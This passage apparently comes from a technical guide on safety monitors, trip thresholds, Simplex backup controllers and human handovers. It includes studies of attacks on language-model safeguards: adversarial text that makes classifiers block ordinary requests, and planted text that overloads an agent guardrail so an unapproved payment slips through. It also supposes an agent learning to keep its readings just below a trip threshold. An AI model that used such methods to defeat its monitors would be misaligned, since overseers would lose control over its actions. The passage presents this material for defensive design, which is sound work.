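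The limit on false alarms is much looser than the estimate of the delay. With *h* at 9.21, a rough calculation gives several hundred thousand outputs between false alarms, far more than the 10,000 the shop asked for. A threshold of about 5 would give close to 10,000 and detect the fault after roughly 160 outputs. The shop should therefore use the formula as a safe starting point, then simulate the test and lower the threshold until false alarms are as frequent as it can accept.

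Among all tests with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay, a result that *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits to George Moustakides in 1986. But the proof assumes that the designer knows the error rates before and after the change. If the refund agent's rate rises to 12 percent instead of 6, the same test detects it in about 97 outputs. If it rises only to 3 percent, the average score is negative, the sum keeps returning to zero, and the test may run for a very long time without tripping. A designer should therefore set the second rate to the lowest increased rate worth acting on.

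The test also needs labelled outcomes. The shop runs 20 checks a day and each takes two weeks to settle, so 345 results take about a month to arrive. The shop could run CUSUM on a faster signal, such as the hourly approval rate, but a change in approvals may be harmless.

### Voting among monitors

Another way to reduce false trips is to use several monitors and trip only when a set number of them agree. Suppose each has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and misses 5 percent of faulty hours, and their errors are independent.

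| Rule for a trip | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False trips in 9,990 healthy hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor | 1% | 5% | 100 |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% | 199 |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 3 |

With two monitors, a designer can reduce false trips only by increasing missed trips, and vice versa. Requiring two votes out of three reduces both, because either error then requires two monitors to be wrong in the same hour. The two-of-four rule for a reactor's neutron channels works similarly.

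The gain from the two-of-three rule depends on the monitors making errors independently. Suppose half of each monitor's errors come from causes that affect all three at once, such as a shared database or an unusual type of request. The rule then gives false alarms in 0.51 percent of healthy hours, or 51 false trips in 10,000 hours instead of 3, and misses 2.7 percent of faulty hours.

Monitors built on language models may share even more of their errors, because developers train the models on similar data. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models guessing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed in 42 percent of the cases where both were wrong, against 13 percent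 for random guessing.

The same research tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A language model that monitors the refund agent could approve wrong refunds for the same reason.

Voting can do worse than relying on the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, on average, and could outvote the rest.

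Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these experiments tested monitors watching a live system, so their percentages cannot go straight into the table. But they do give an operator reason to test whether her monitors' errors are independent. She can run the monitors on recorded faults and count how often two miss the same one. If each misses 5 percent of faults and their errors are independent, a given pair should both miss about 1 fault in 400. If they both miss 1 in 40, a third monitor of the same kind will help much less than the table suggests. She would probably gain more from one that reads a different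 signal, such as complaints or breaches of a fixed rule about payments.

### The insulin pump that many users switched off

False trips cost more than staff time if they persuade people to abandon the system, as happened with an early automated insulin pump. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, but too much of it can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose. In September 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system to adjust the background dose automatically using a glucose sensor. (Users still had to enter their meals.)

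The 670G had three states for the background dose:

- **Automatic.** The pump adjusts the dose according to the sensor's readings.
- **Temporary fixed dose.** If the pump cannot rely on the readings, it delivers a constant dose for a limited time while the user deals with the problem.
- **Manual.** The pump follows a schedule programmed in advance, and the user has to act before automatic control can resume.

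This graded design is sensible because the temporary state keeps insulin flowing without relying on the doubtful signal. But the pump left automatic mode often. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a study of children and adolescents, reported an average of 5.1 exits a week over three months. The rate fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month, so experience helped, but even the lower rate amounts to more than 200 exits a year.

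Many users gave up on automatic mode:

- Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61. At least 28 percent had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33 percent by twelve.
- Berget, Messer and colleagues (2020), in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real‐world*, followed 92 children and young adults. Thirty percent stopped within six months. The group's average time in automatic mode fell from 65.5 percent in the first month to 51.2 percent in the sixth.
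- Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, looked back at the records of 71 children. Ten stopped, and time in automatic mode fell from 78 to 63 percent over six months.

Sensor trouble was the most common reason for stopping in Lal's study, given by 16 of the 26 people who had stopped. Others mentioned supplies, fear of low glucose or a preference for injections. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, adds the work of calibrating the sensor with fingerprick tests and the number of alarms, some of which disturbed sleep.

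Some exits followed real sensor failures or glucose that had stayed too high, so not every exit was a false trip, and the studies do not report how many were unnecessary. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot show that exits caused people to stop. Losing automatic mode probably still mattered to patients. In both Lal's and Berget's studies, people who used it more had better average glucose, though this may be partly because people who manage their diabetes well find it easier to keep the mode running.

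Medtronic's next pump, the 780G, had fewer interruptions. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* reports 1.0 exit a week, of which the system triggered 0.4 and users triggered 0.5. Those patients were a different group from the children in the earlier count, so the pump may not explain the whole difference. The FLAIR trial is stronger evidence because it compared the newer system directly with the 670G. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, adolescents and young adults using the newer system spent more time in the target glucose range, had fewer alerts, and spent a similar amount of time with low glucose.

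Medtronic also improved the signal. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* explains that the 780G can use a newer sensor that needs no fingerprick calibration, while the older one needs it every 12 hours. Raising a threshold would have reduced the alarms but caused more missed trips. A more reliable sensor can reduce both, so a designer with too many false trips should check the signal before changing the threshold.

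### When people know where the threshold is

The pump's users could ignore its alarms or switch them off, but their opinion of a threshold did not change their blood glucose. In a stock market, knowing the threshold can affect the readings, because the traders who know it also set the prices being measured.

A market *circuit breaker* halts trading after a large fall in prices, to give people time to think. China introduced one for its stock markets at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5 percent from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

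The rule first applied on Monday, 4 January. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 p.m. Prices plunged again when trading resumed, and the market closed early. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day at about 10, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016). Investors traded for roughly a quarter of an hour that day. China suspended the rule on 8 January.

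Critics blamed the *magnet effect*, in which prices move faster towards a threshold because traders know it is there. An investor who might have waited sells when the index is down 4 percent, because at 5 percent she may be unable to sell. Her sale pushes the index closer to 5 percent and gives others a reason to hurry. China's two thresholds were also only 2 percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the second. The thresholds in US stock markets are further apart, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent.

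Researchers disagree about whether this happened. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days and found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility. They also found that shortages of buyers or sellers, and differences in what traders knew, influenced the magnet effect near the thresholds. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used intraday price data and found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

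It is hard to settle the matter with only two days of data. A decline that deepens from 5 to 7 percent soon after a halt is consistent with the magnet effect, but bad news could have caused the same decline without any circuit breaker. The evidence that thresholds attract trading is somewhat better for a different Chinese rule, which limits how far a single stock's price may move in a day. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* reports that large investors bought heavily on days when stocks hit their upper limit, which pushed prices up faster, and that these purchases predicted a later fall. Single-stock limits take effect far more often than market-wide halts, so researchers have many more cases to compare.

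A known threshold can change behaviour around an AI system as well. If customers learn that the refund agent pays up to $100 without approval, some will split a $300 claim into three. If customers hear that the agent is about to lose its power to pay, those with doubtful claims will hurry to submit them. Staff can also distort the readings, such as by not recording borderline errors because a trip would mean a day of extra work. An agent rewarded in training for staying in the normal state could learn to keep its readings just below the threshold, even if nobody intended it.

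The shop can count a customer's total claims over a month instead of checking each claim against the limit, which makes splitting a large claim pointless. It can also keep the exact threshold private or vary it a little. A stock exchange has less freedom to do this, because a trader who discovered a secret threshold would have an unfair advantage.

### Trips that someone provokes

A trip that stops a system also gives people a way to stop it on purpose. An attacker who wants to hurt the shop can shut out legitimate customers by triggering a false alarm in the refund agent's monitor, without breaking into the agent itself.

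Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how easily this works against language model safeguards. They assumed an attacker who can add a little text to a victim's requests, for example by tampering with a template in the victim's software. The added text looked harmless to a person but made the safeguard classify ordinary requests as unsafe.

An attacker with full access to the internal parameters of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that anyone can download, could block more than 97 percent of a user's requests with about 30 characters of text. Older versions of Llama Guard were somewhat less vulnerable, so improvements in catching harmful requests had not made the classifier more resistant to this attack. Without access to a model's parameters, the attack blocked at most 53 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and less than 16 percent of requests to GPT-4o.

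Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the rates may not apply today. The attack also requires access to the victim's software. But the results show that a safeguard's ordinary false-positive rate is a poor predictor of its rate when someone is trying to raise it. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless request in 100 can flag nearly all of them after a small change to the text.

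Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences against manipulated text. Both reduced the attack's success rate, but they made the safeguard less accurate on ordinary traffic, where it caught less than 30 percent of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10 percent of safe ones.

#### Overloading the monitor

An attacker can also try to keep a monitor too busy to reach a decision. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Shield to Target* on *guardrails*, language models that review each action before an agent takes it. Text planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page, could make the guardrail reason for far longer than usual. In one test, an agent attempted ten shopping tasks, and the guardrail had 30 seconds to review each action.

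- **If the system blocked an action when time ran out,** it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. It had completed five without the attack.
- **If the system allowed the action,** the agent completed six tasks. In one of them, ten reviews ran out of time, and the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had never approved.

With only ten tasks, the difference between three and six is weak evidence. The unreviewed payment matters more, because the guardrail was there to prevent it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker succeeds whether the guardrail fails open or closed, but the two outcomes are rarely equally harmful.

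The damage can also spread to other agents that share the same guardrail. In a separate test, planted text reached one agent, and the shared guardrail took more than 12 minutes on a single review. The other agents did 23 percent less work and waited around two minutes for their own reviews, though nothing was wrong with them. The guardrail was a common cause of the delays, like the shared server in the robotaxi fleet example.

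#### Limiting what one trip can do

The most useful defence is often to limit how much a single trip affects. Suppose the shop halts the refund agent for everyone after five suspicious messages in an hour. One attacker can then send 200 customers an hour to a queue. If the same five messages restrict only the account that sent them, the attacker mostly inconveniences herself. An attacker who has taken over another customer's account or software, as Zhang and colleagues assumed, can still provoke a trip that harms that customer, but the other customers are unaffected.

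The same approach works for overload. The shop can limit how much of the monitor's time each task uses. A task that reaches its limit waits for an employee, while the monitor continues to check the other tasks. A fixed payment limit in the payment system adds a check that does not depend on how long any model takes to reason.

Trips limited to one account can miss faults that are spread thinly across many. An agent with an old returns policy might make one mistake for each of 500 customers, and no single account would look unusual. The shop therefore also needs a trip that restricts the agent for everyone, and it should base that trip on signals that an outsider cannot easily influence. Staff checks of randomly chosen refunds are a good choice, because an attacker who sends many strange messages won't change the results unless she causes wrong decisions on a large share of all requests.

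Requiring independent signals to agree also makes a false trip harder to provoke, but the voting rule determines which attack is easier. If both of two monitors must raise an alarm, an attacker has to fool both to stop the service but silence only one to prevent a trip. If either monitor can cause a trip, these requirements are reversed. If two of three monitors must agree, the attacker has to defeat two for either purpose. As with accidental errors, requiring agreement helps only if the monitors differ. Zhang and colleagues found that text designed to fool Llama Guard 3 also caused Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, to block 66 percent of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7 percent.

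## Switching to a simpler backup controller

When a monitor trips, the refund agent can leave its cases for an employee, but a moving car still needs steering and braking many times a second. A *backup controller* is a simpler, better-verified controller that takes over when the main one is no longer trustworthy. *Verified* means that engineers have shown, by proof or exhaustive checking, that the controller meets a stated safety requirement. A fallback model is weaker than the main model, but nobody has verified it in this sense.

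The best-known way to combine two such controllers is the *Simplex architecture*. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who is one of them. Its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has three parts:

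- The main controller performs well but is unverified. It may be a neural network.
- The backup controller is simple and verified. It may do nothing except brake.
- The monitor switches from the main controller to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

This monitor uses physical measurements such as speed and distance to work out where the machine is and where the next command could take it, so it doesn't have to recognize a wrong answer. Even if nobody understands why a neural network proposed an absurd command, engineers can still calculate what that command would do to the machine.

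### The recoverable region

A machine can be undamaged but already impossible to save. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which cannot stop in time.

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it exactly. In state *s*, the backup gives the command *β*(*s*), and any command *a* takes the system to the state *f*(*s*, *a*) by the next check. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

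- *R* contains no unsafe state.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is also in *R*.

Under the second condition, a backup that takes over inside the region keeps the machine inside it. The region therefore depends on the backup as well as the machine. A backup that could steer around an obstacle would have a larger region than one that only brakes, but it would be harder to verify.

The monitor should switch if any command possible in the next decision period (the time until its next check) could take the system outside *R*. A less cautious monitor checks only the command the main controller has proposed, simulating it for one period and switching if the result lies outside *R*. If the machine's response is uncertain, the monitor has to calculate and check every state the command might lead to.

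### A braking example

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and its main controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared.

Stopping from speed *v* with braking *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), which here is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. The car is in the recoverable region as long as the obstacle is more than 10 metres away. But the monitor has to allow for the main controller's worst possible action before the next check, which is to accelerate for the whole 0.1 seconds.

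1. The car covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 metres per second.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres.

The total is 11.41 metres, so the monitor must switch once the obstacle is about 11.4 metres away.

Suppose the designer had set the switch at 10 metres instead. A check at 10.2 metres would not trigger it. If the car then accelerated, it would be 9.19 metres from the obstacle at the next check, and even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second.

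A slower monitor has to switch earlier, at 17.35 metres if its decision period is half a second. A monitor that checks the proposed command can switch later. At the original, shorter period, if the main controller proposes to hold the car's speed, the car needs 1 metre for the next period and 10 to stop, so the monitor can leave that controller in charge until 11 metres.

### The safety argument and its premises

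Suppose the car starts inside the recoverable region. At each check, either no possible command can take it out of the region before the next check, or the backup takes over and keeps it inside. The car therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model of the vehicle is correct.
2. The sensors report the vehicle's state and surroundings correctly.
3. The backup controller does what its verification established.
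4. The switch happens in time.

None of these four claims is about the quality of the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety verification, though they still want some confidence in it. Engineers have to establish four smaller claims, any of which can be false, instead of proving something about a neural network.

The model may be based on a dry road when the actual road is wet. If the brakes can slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, a car that switches 11.4 metres from the obstacle needs 16.7 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 5.6 metres per second. The designer could assume wet roads at all times, but the car would then switch at 18.4 metres, and on dry days many of those switches would be false trips.

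Even a working detector can miss obstacles. Bansal and colleagues use a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance *x* only if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. A low obstacle may therefore go undetected until the car is close, which limits how fast the car can safely travel. If detection of an obstacle is guaranteed only within 15 metres, the car in the example can safely travel at no more than about 11.5 metres per second.

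A backup can also meet its stated requirement and still do harm if the requirement omits a hazard. Phan and colleagues simulated an automatic insulin pump whose backup turns the insulin off. Nothing can remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to switch to the backup while the patient's glucose can still stay above the dangerously low level without another dose. They define only low glucose as unsafe, so a backup that left the insulin off all day would meet the requirement, although the patient's glucose could rise dangerously. Likewise, a proof that a car never hits anything in front of it does not rule out a collision with a lorry behind it.

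The fourth premise can fail if the monitor shares a computer with the neural network and has to wait for processor time. Nesti and colleagues separated the two with software that reserves processors and memory for the safety functions. In one of their machines, the network had 4 milliseconds to receive each measurement and return a command. The slowest of 10,000 measured rounds took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the limit. Their monitor switches to the backup controller when a command is missing, so a late command doesn't leave the machine uncontrolled.

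### Doing without a verified backup

Verifying a backup controller can be very hard when the machine's motion is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for a verified backup in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control). Their monitor instead checks a complete plan at every step.

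1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup adds more commands to it, making a plan that ends in a condition the system can remain in, such as parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the last plan that passed.

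If the system starts with a checked plan, it always has one available. It stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. But the monitor has much more to calculate, and it still needs a correct model and correct sensing.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulations. In one, 12 robots started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

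In another case, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
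| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the margin above the required 1,500 feet was half a foot. That is enough in a simulation where the aircraft behave exactly as the model predicts, which real aircraft do not. The requirement does leave some room for error, because 1,500 feet is three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision.

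Computing time is another limit. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in each two-second decision period. Without faster code or several processors, a real system would keep returning to its stored plan. The first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle indefinitely, which in practice is safe only until the fuel runs low.

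### Retraining the main controller

In the original Simplex design, the main controller stays off after a switch until someone turns it back on. Phan and colleagues retrain it while the backup is in control and let it resume automatically ("Who may stop a system and who may restart it" covers restart rules). During retraining, the main controller, a neural network, keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. The training software simulates each command, gives it a large penalty if it would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region, and otherwise scores it on performance.

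They tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They then ran the network from 1,000 starting points without any backup.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an unsafe command | 100 | 79 | 8 |
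| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training, probably because the updates came from situations in which the network was going wrong. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the course.

The insulin pump's network improved even more, giving an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained it, so this result is weak evidence of how much retraining would help a controller that was already good.

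Retraining the network makes switches to the backup controller less frequent, but the backup is still needed. After retraining, the rover's network still gave an unsafe command in 8 of 1,000 runs. Retraining also can't correct an error in the recoverable region, because the penalties would train the network to stay within the wrong boundary.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Some of the strongest evidence from actual use comes from a system that backs up a human pilot. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls it up. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to decide when to act, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The Air Force began installing it on F-16s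 in September 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio three times to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

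The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The total may have grown, since technicians were still maintaining the system on F-16s in March 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026). Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says its system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but this is a developer's estimate. The count of saves also depends on judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easy when the pilot was an unconscious student but may be harder in other cases.

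Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose, and a cautious monitor would keep interrupting them. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. To limit nuisance activations, the designers made the system wait until the last instant, so it switches close to the edge of the recoverable region.

A late switch reduces false trips but leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the aircraft's position, so the developers had to test the system heavily. Air and Space Forces Magazine reported 141 hours of test flights with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. Neither the test total nor the number of saves measures how often the system interrupts pilots needlessly in service. The terrain map doesn't include other aircraft, and the laboratory has developed a separate system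 to prevent midair collisions.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two physical machines with neural networks as their main controllers. The first was a pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. Their monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. After someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards the edge, and the monitor switched to the backup controller, which restored its balance.

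This monitor checked only the pendulum's present state, like the car's monitor that waits until 10 metres. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting one step ahead. They left the prediction out partly because the controller had so little time, and partly because they expected their estimated region to be smaller than the real one, which would provide an informal margin. The omission caused no failure in their experiments. They also varied the numbers in their model by 5 percent and found no unrecoverable state inside the estimated region, but such sampling cannot rule one out.

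The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor. Its network steered using three distances from a laser scanner, and the monitor and backup relied on the same scanner. A camera only recognized a code that marked the end of the corridor. The backup capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost of three zones around the rover and at 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person gave permission to continue. The team found these values by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor.

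The rover stopped short of a wall when the network commanded a speed close to the maximum of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands, and the backup limited them enough for the rover to finish the course.

The zones at the rover's sides were less secure. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so wide side zones would have caused constant false stops. Nesti and colleagues made them narrower because they assumed the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. Their simulated attack broke that limit. The rover got through without a collision, but the design depended on the main controller staying within its speed limit, which is the kind of assumption Simplex is supposed to avoid.

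### Letting the safety layer use the network's output

A safety layer that relies on nothing from the main controller may stop the system far too often. Bansal and colleagues worked on an earlier design for driverless cars, Perception Simplex, in which a simple laser-based detector applies the brakes if the neural network misses an obstacle. The detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for some obstacles in the next lane.

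*Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection. That layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Bansal and colleagues simulated both designs with a network that failed to see a stationary obstacle, and ran each test ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
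|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 7 |

With a second change, the safety layer sends the obstacle's location to the driving software, which can then plan a way around the obstacle before the brakes come on. In a separate simulator, the car with this change finished 29 of 39 routes where an obstacle blocked its lane.

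The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. That is fair, but using the information twice does add risk when lane and obstacle detection both fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone causes an accident, *f*₂ the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an accident is then

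*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

With invented values of 10, 50 and 50 percent, this comes to 32.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for Perception Simplex and 55 percent for the network alone.

How much this matters depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output, but in their test one network produced both from the same camera and laser scanner. Glare or an unfamiliar road could therefore disrupt both, which would make the unprotected case more frequent than the separate failure rates suggest.

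### Can Simplex work for language-model agents?

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, including language models. The model proposes actions but may carry them out only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. The monitor can reject or modify a single action, which they call *shielding*, or hand control to a verified controller that brakes, hovers or aborts a landing.

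Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the complete design. They note that the first step is difficult because someone has to turn an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" into a condition that a program can check, and the right condition depends on context. They also warn that a threshold found by testing provides evidence about a system's behaviour but does not formally guarantee it.

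The scheme also fits some of the risks of an agent that handles only text and payments. Suppose the shop wants its refund agents to pay out no more than $5,000 a day in total. The backup is a short program that refuses every payment and queues the request. If five copies of the agent can each send up to $400 between checks, they could pay out another $2,000 before the next check, so the monitor has to switch when the total reaches $3,000, just as the car has to switch at 11.4 metres. If the payment system checks payments one at a time before sending them, it can instead reject only the payment that would exceed the limit.

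Staying within the limit doesn't make the refunds correct, though. The premises hold up much less well when the requirement is a right decision.

| Premise | Agent must not overspend | Agent must decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | Payments add up | No model predicts which decisions will be wrong |
| Correct sensing | The payment record | The right answer, which the monitor doesn't have |
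| Verified backup | A program that refuses payments | An employee or another model, neither of them verified |
| Timely switch | A check before each payment | A review that may take longer than the agent can wait |

Engineers have not agreed on a recoverable region for the right-hand column. The switching condition also assumes that the monitor can calculate the worst possible next command, which for the car is an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. For an agent that can run any program and write to anyone, the worst possible command is so harmful that the monitor would have to switch the agent off immediately. Narrow permissions make the calculation possible, which is one more reason to enforce them outside the model.

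In practice, developers often use a second language model as a guardrail to judge each action. Like the guardrail described in "Setting the threshold for a trip", which attackers overloaded, it has neither a calculated region nor a verified backup. Testers can measure how often it works but cannot prove that it will work.

Black-Box Simplex may be easier to adapt, because it needs a checked recovery plan rather than a verified backup controller. For instance, before an agent changes a database, the monitor could require a plan for restoring it and test that plan on a copy. The copy would serve as the model of the system, and for software it can be nearly exact. A recovery plan would not help with a message that reveals a customer's address, because the disclosure can't be undone. The monitor would have to stop that message before it was sent, and recognizing it may take human judgement.

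## Handing control to a person

Where engineers cannot build a verified backup controller, they usually make a person the backup. A *handover* is the transfer of a task from an automated system to a person, and it works only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The person is available.
2. She notices that the system needs her.
3. She understands the situation.
4. She still has the skill to do the task.
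5. She has enough time.

If each of the five conditions holds in 95 percent of the cases in which the ones before it hold, the handover succeeds only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). For the refund agent, availability can fail because the shop is closed for the night. The other conditions are harder to check, because a person can be at her desk, awake and willing, and still be unable to take over.

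### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation undermines the person who is supposed to back it up. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, whose designers automated normal operation and left an operator to watch the controls and step in when something went wrong.

The first difficulty is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep her attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

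Operators need time to understand what a process is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must act at once on an alarm has had no such preparation. Her skill has also faded through disuse, even though handling a plant in trouble takes unusual actions and therefore more skill than routine operation.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same could happen at the shop, where an employee hired after the refund agent was introduced may never have decided a refund herself. The most successful automated systems give people the least practice, so Bainbridge concluded that they may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure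 how often handovers fail, but an air accident 26 years later closely fits her argument.

### Air France 447

The three pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than 20,000 flying hours between them. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what followed.

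The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 after the computers found that the airspeed readings disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The flight controls also changed from normal to alternate law, which left the aircraft without its stall protection. In a *stall*, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose.

The copilot who was flying raised the nose. Within 11 seconds the other copilot had called out the loss of the airspeed readings and the change of control law, and he then asked the flying copilot several times to descend. A stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. The flying copilot selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft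 was losing 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

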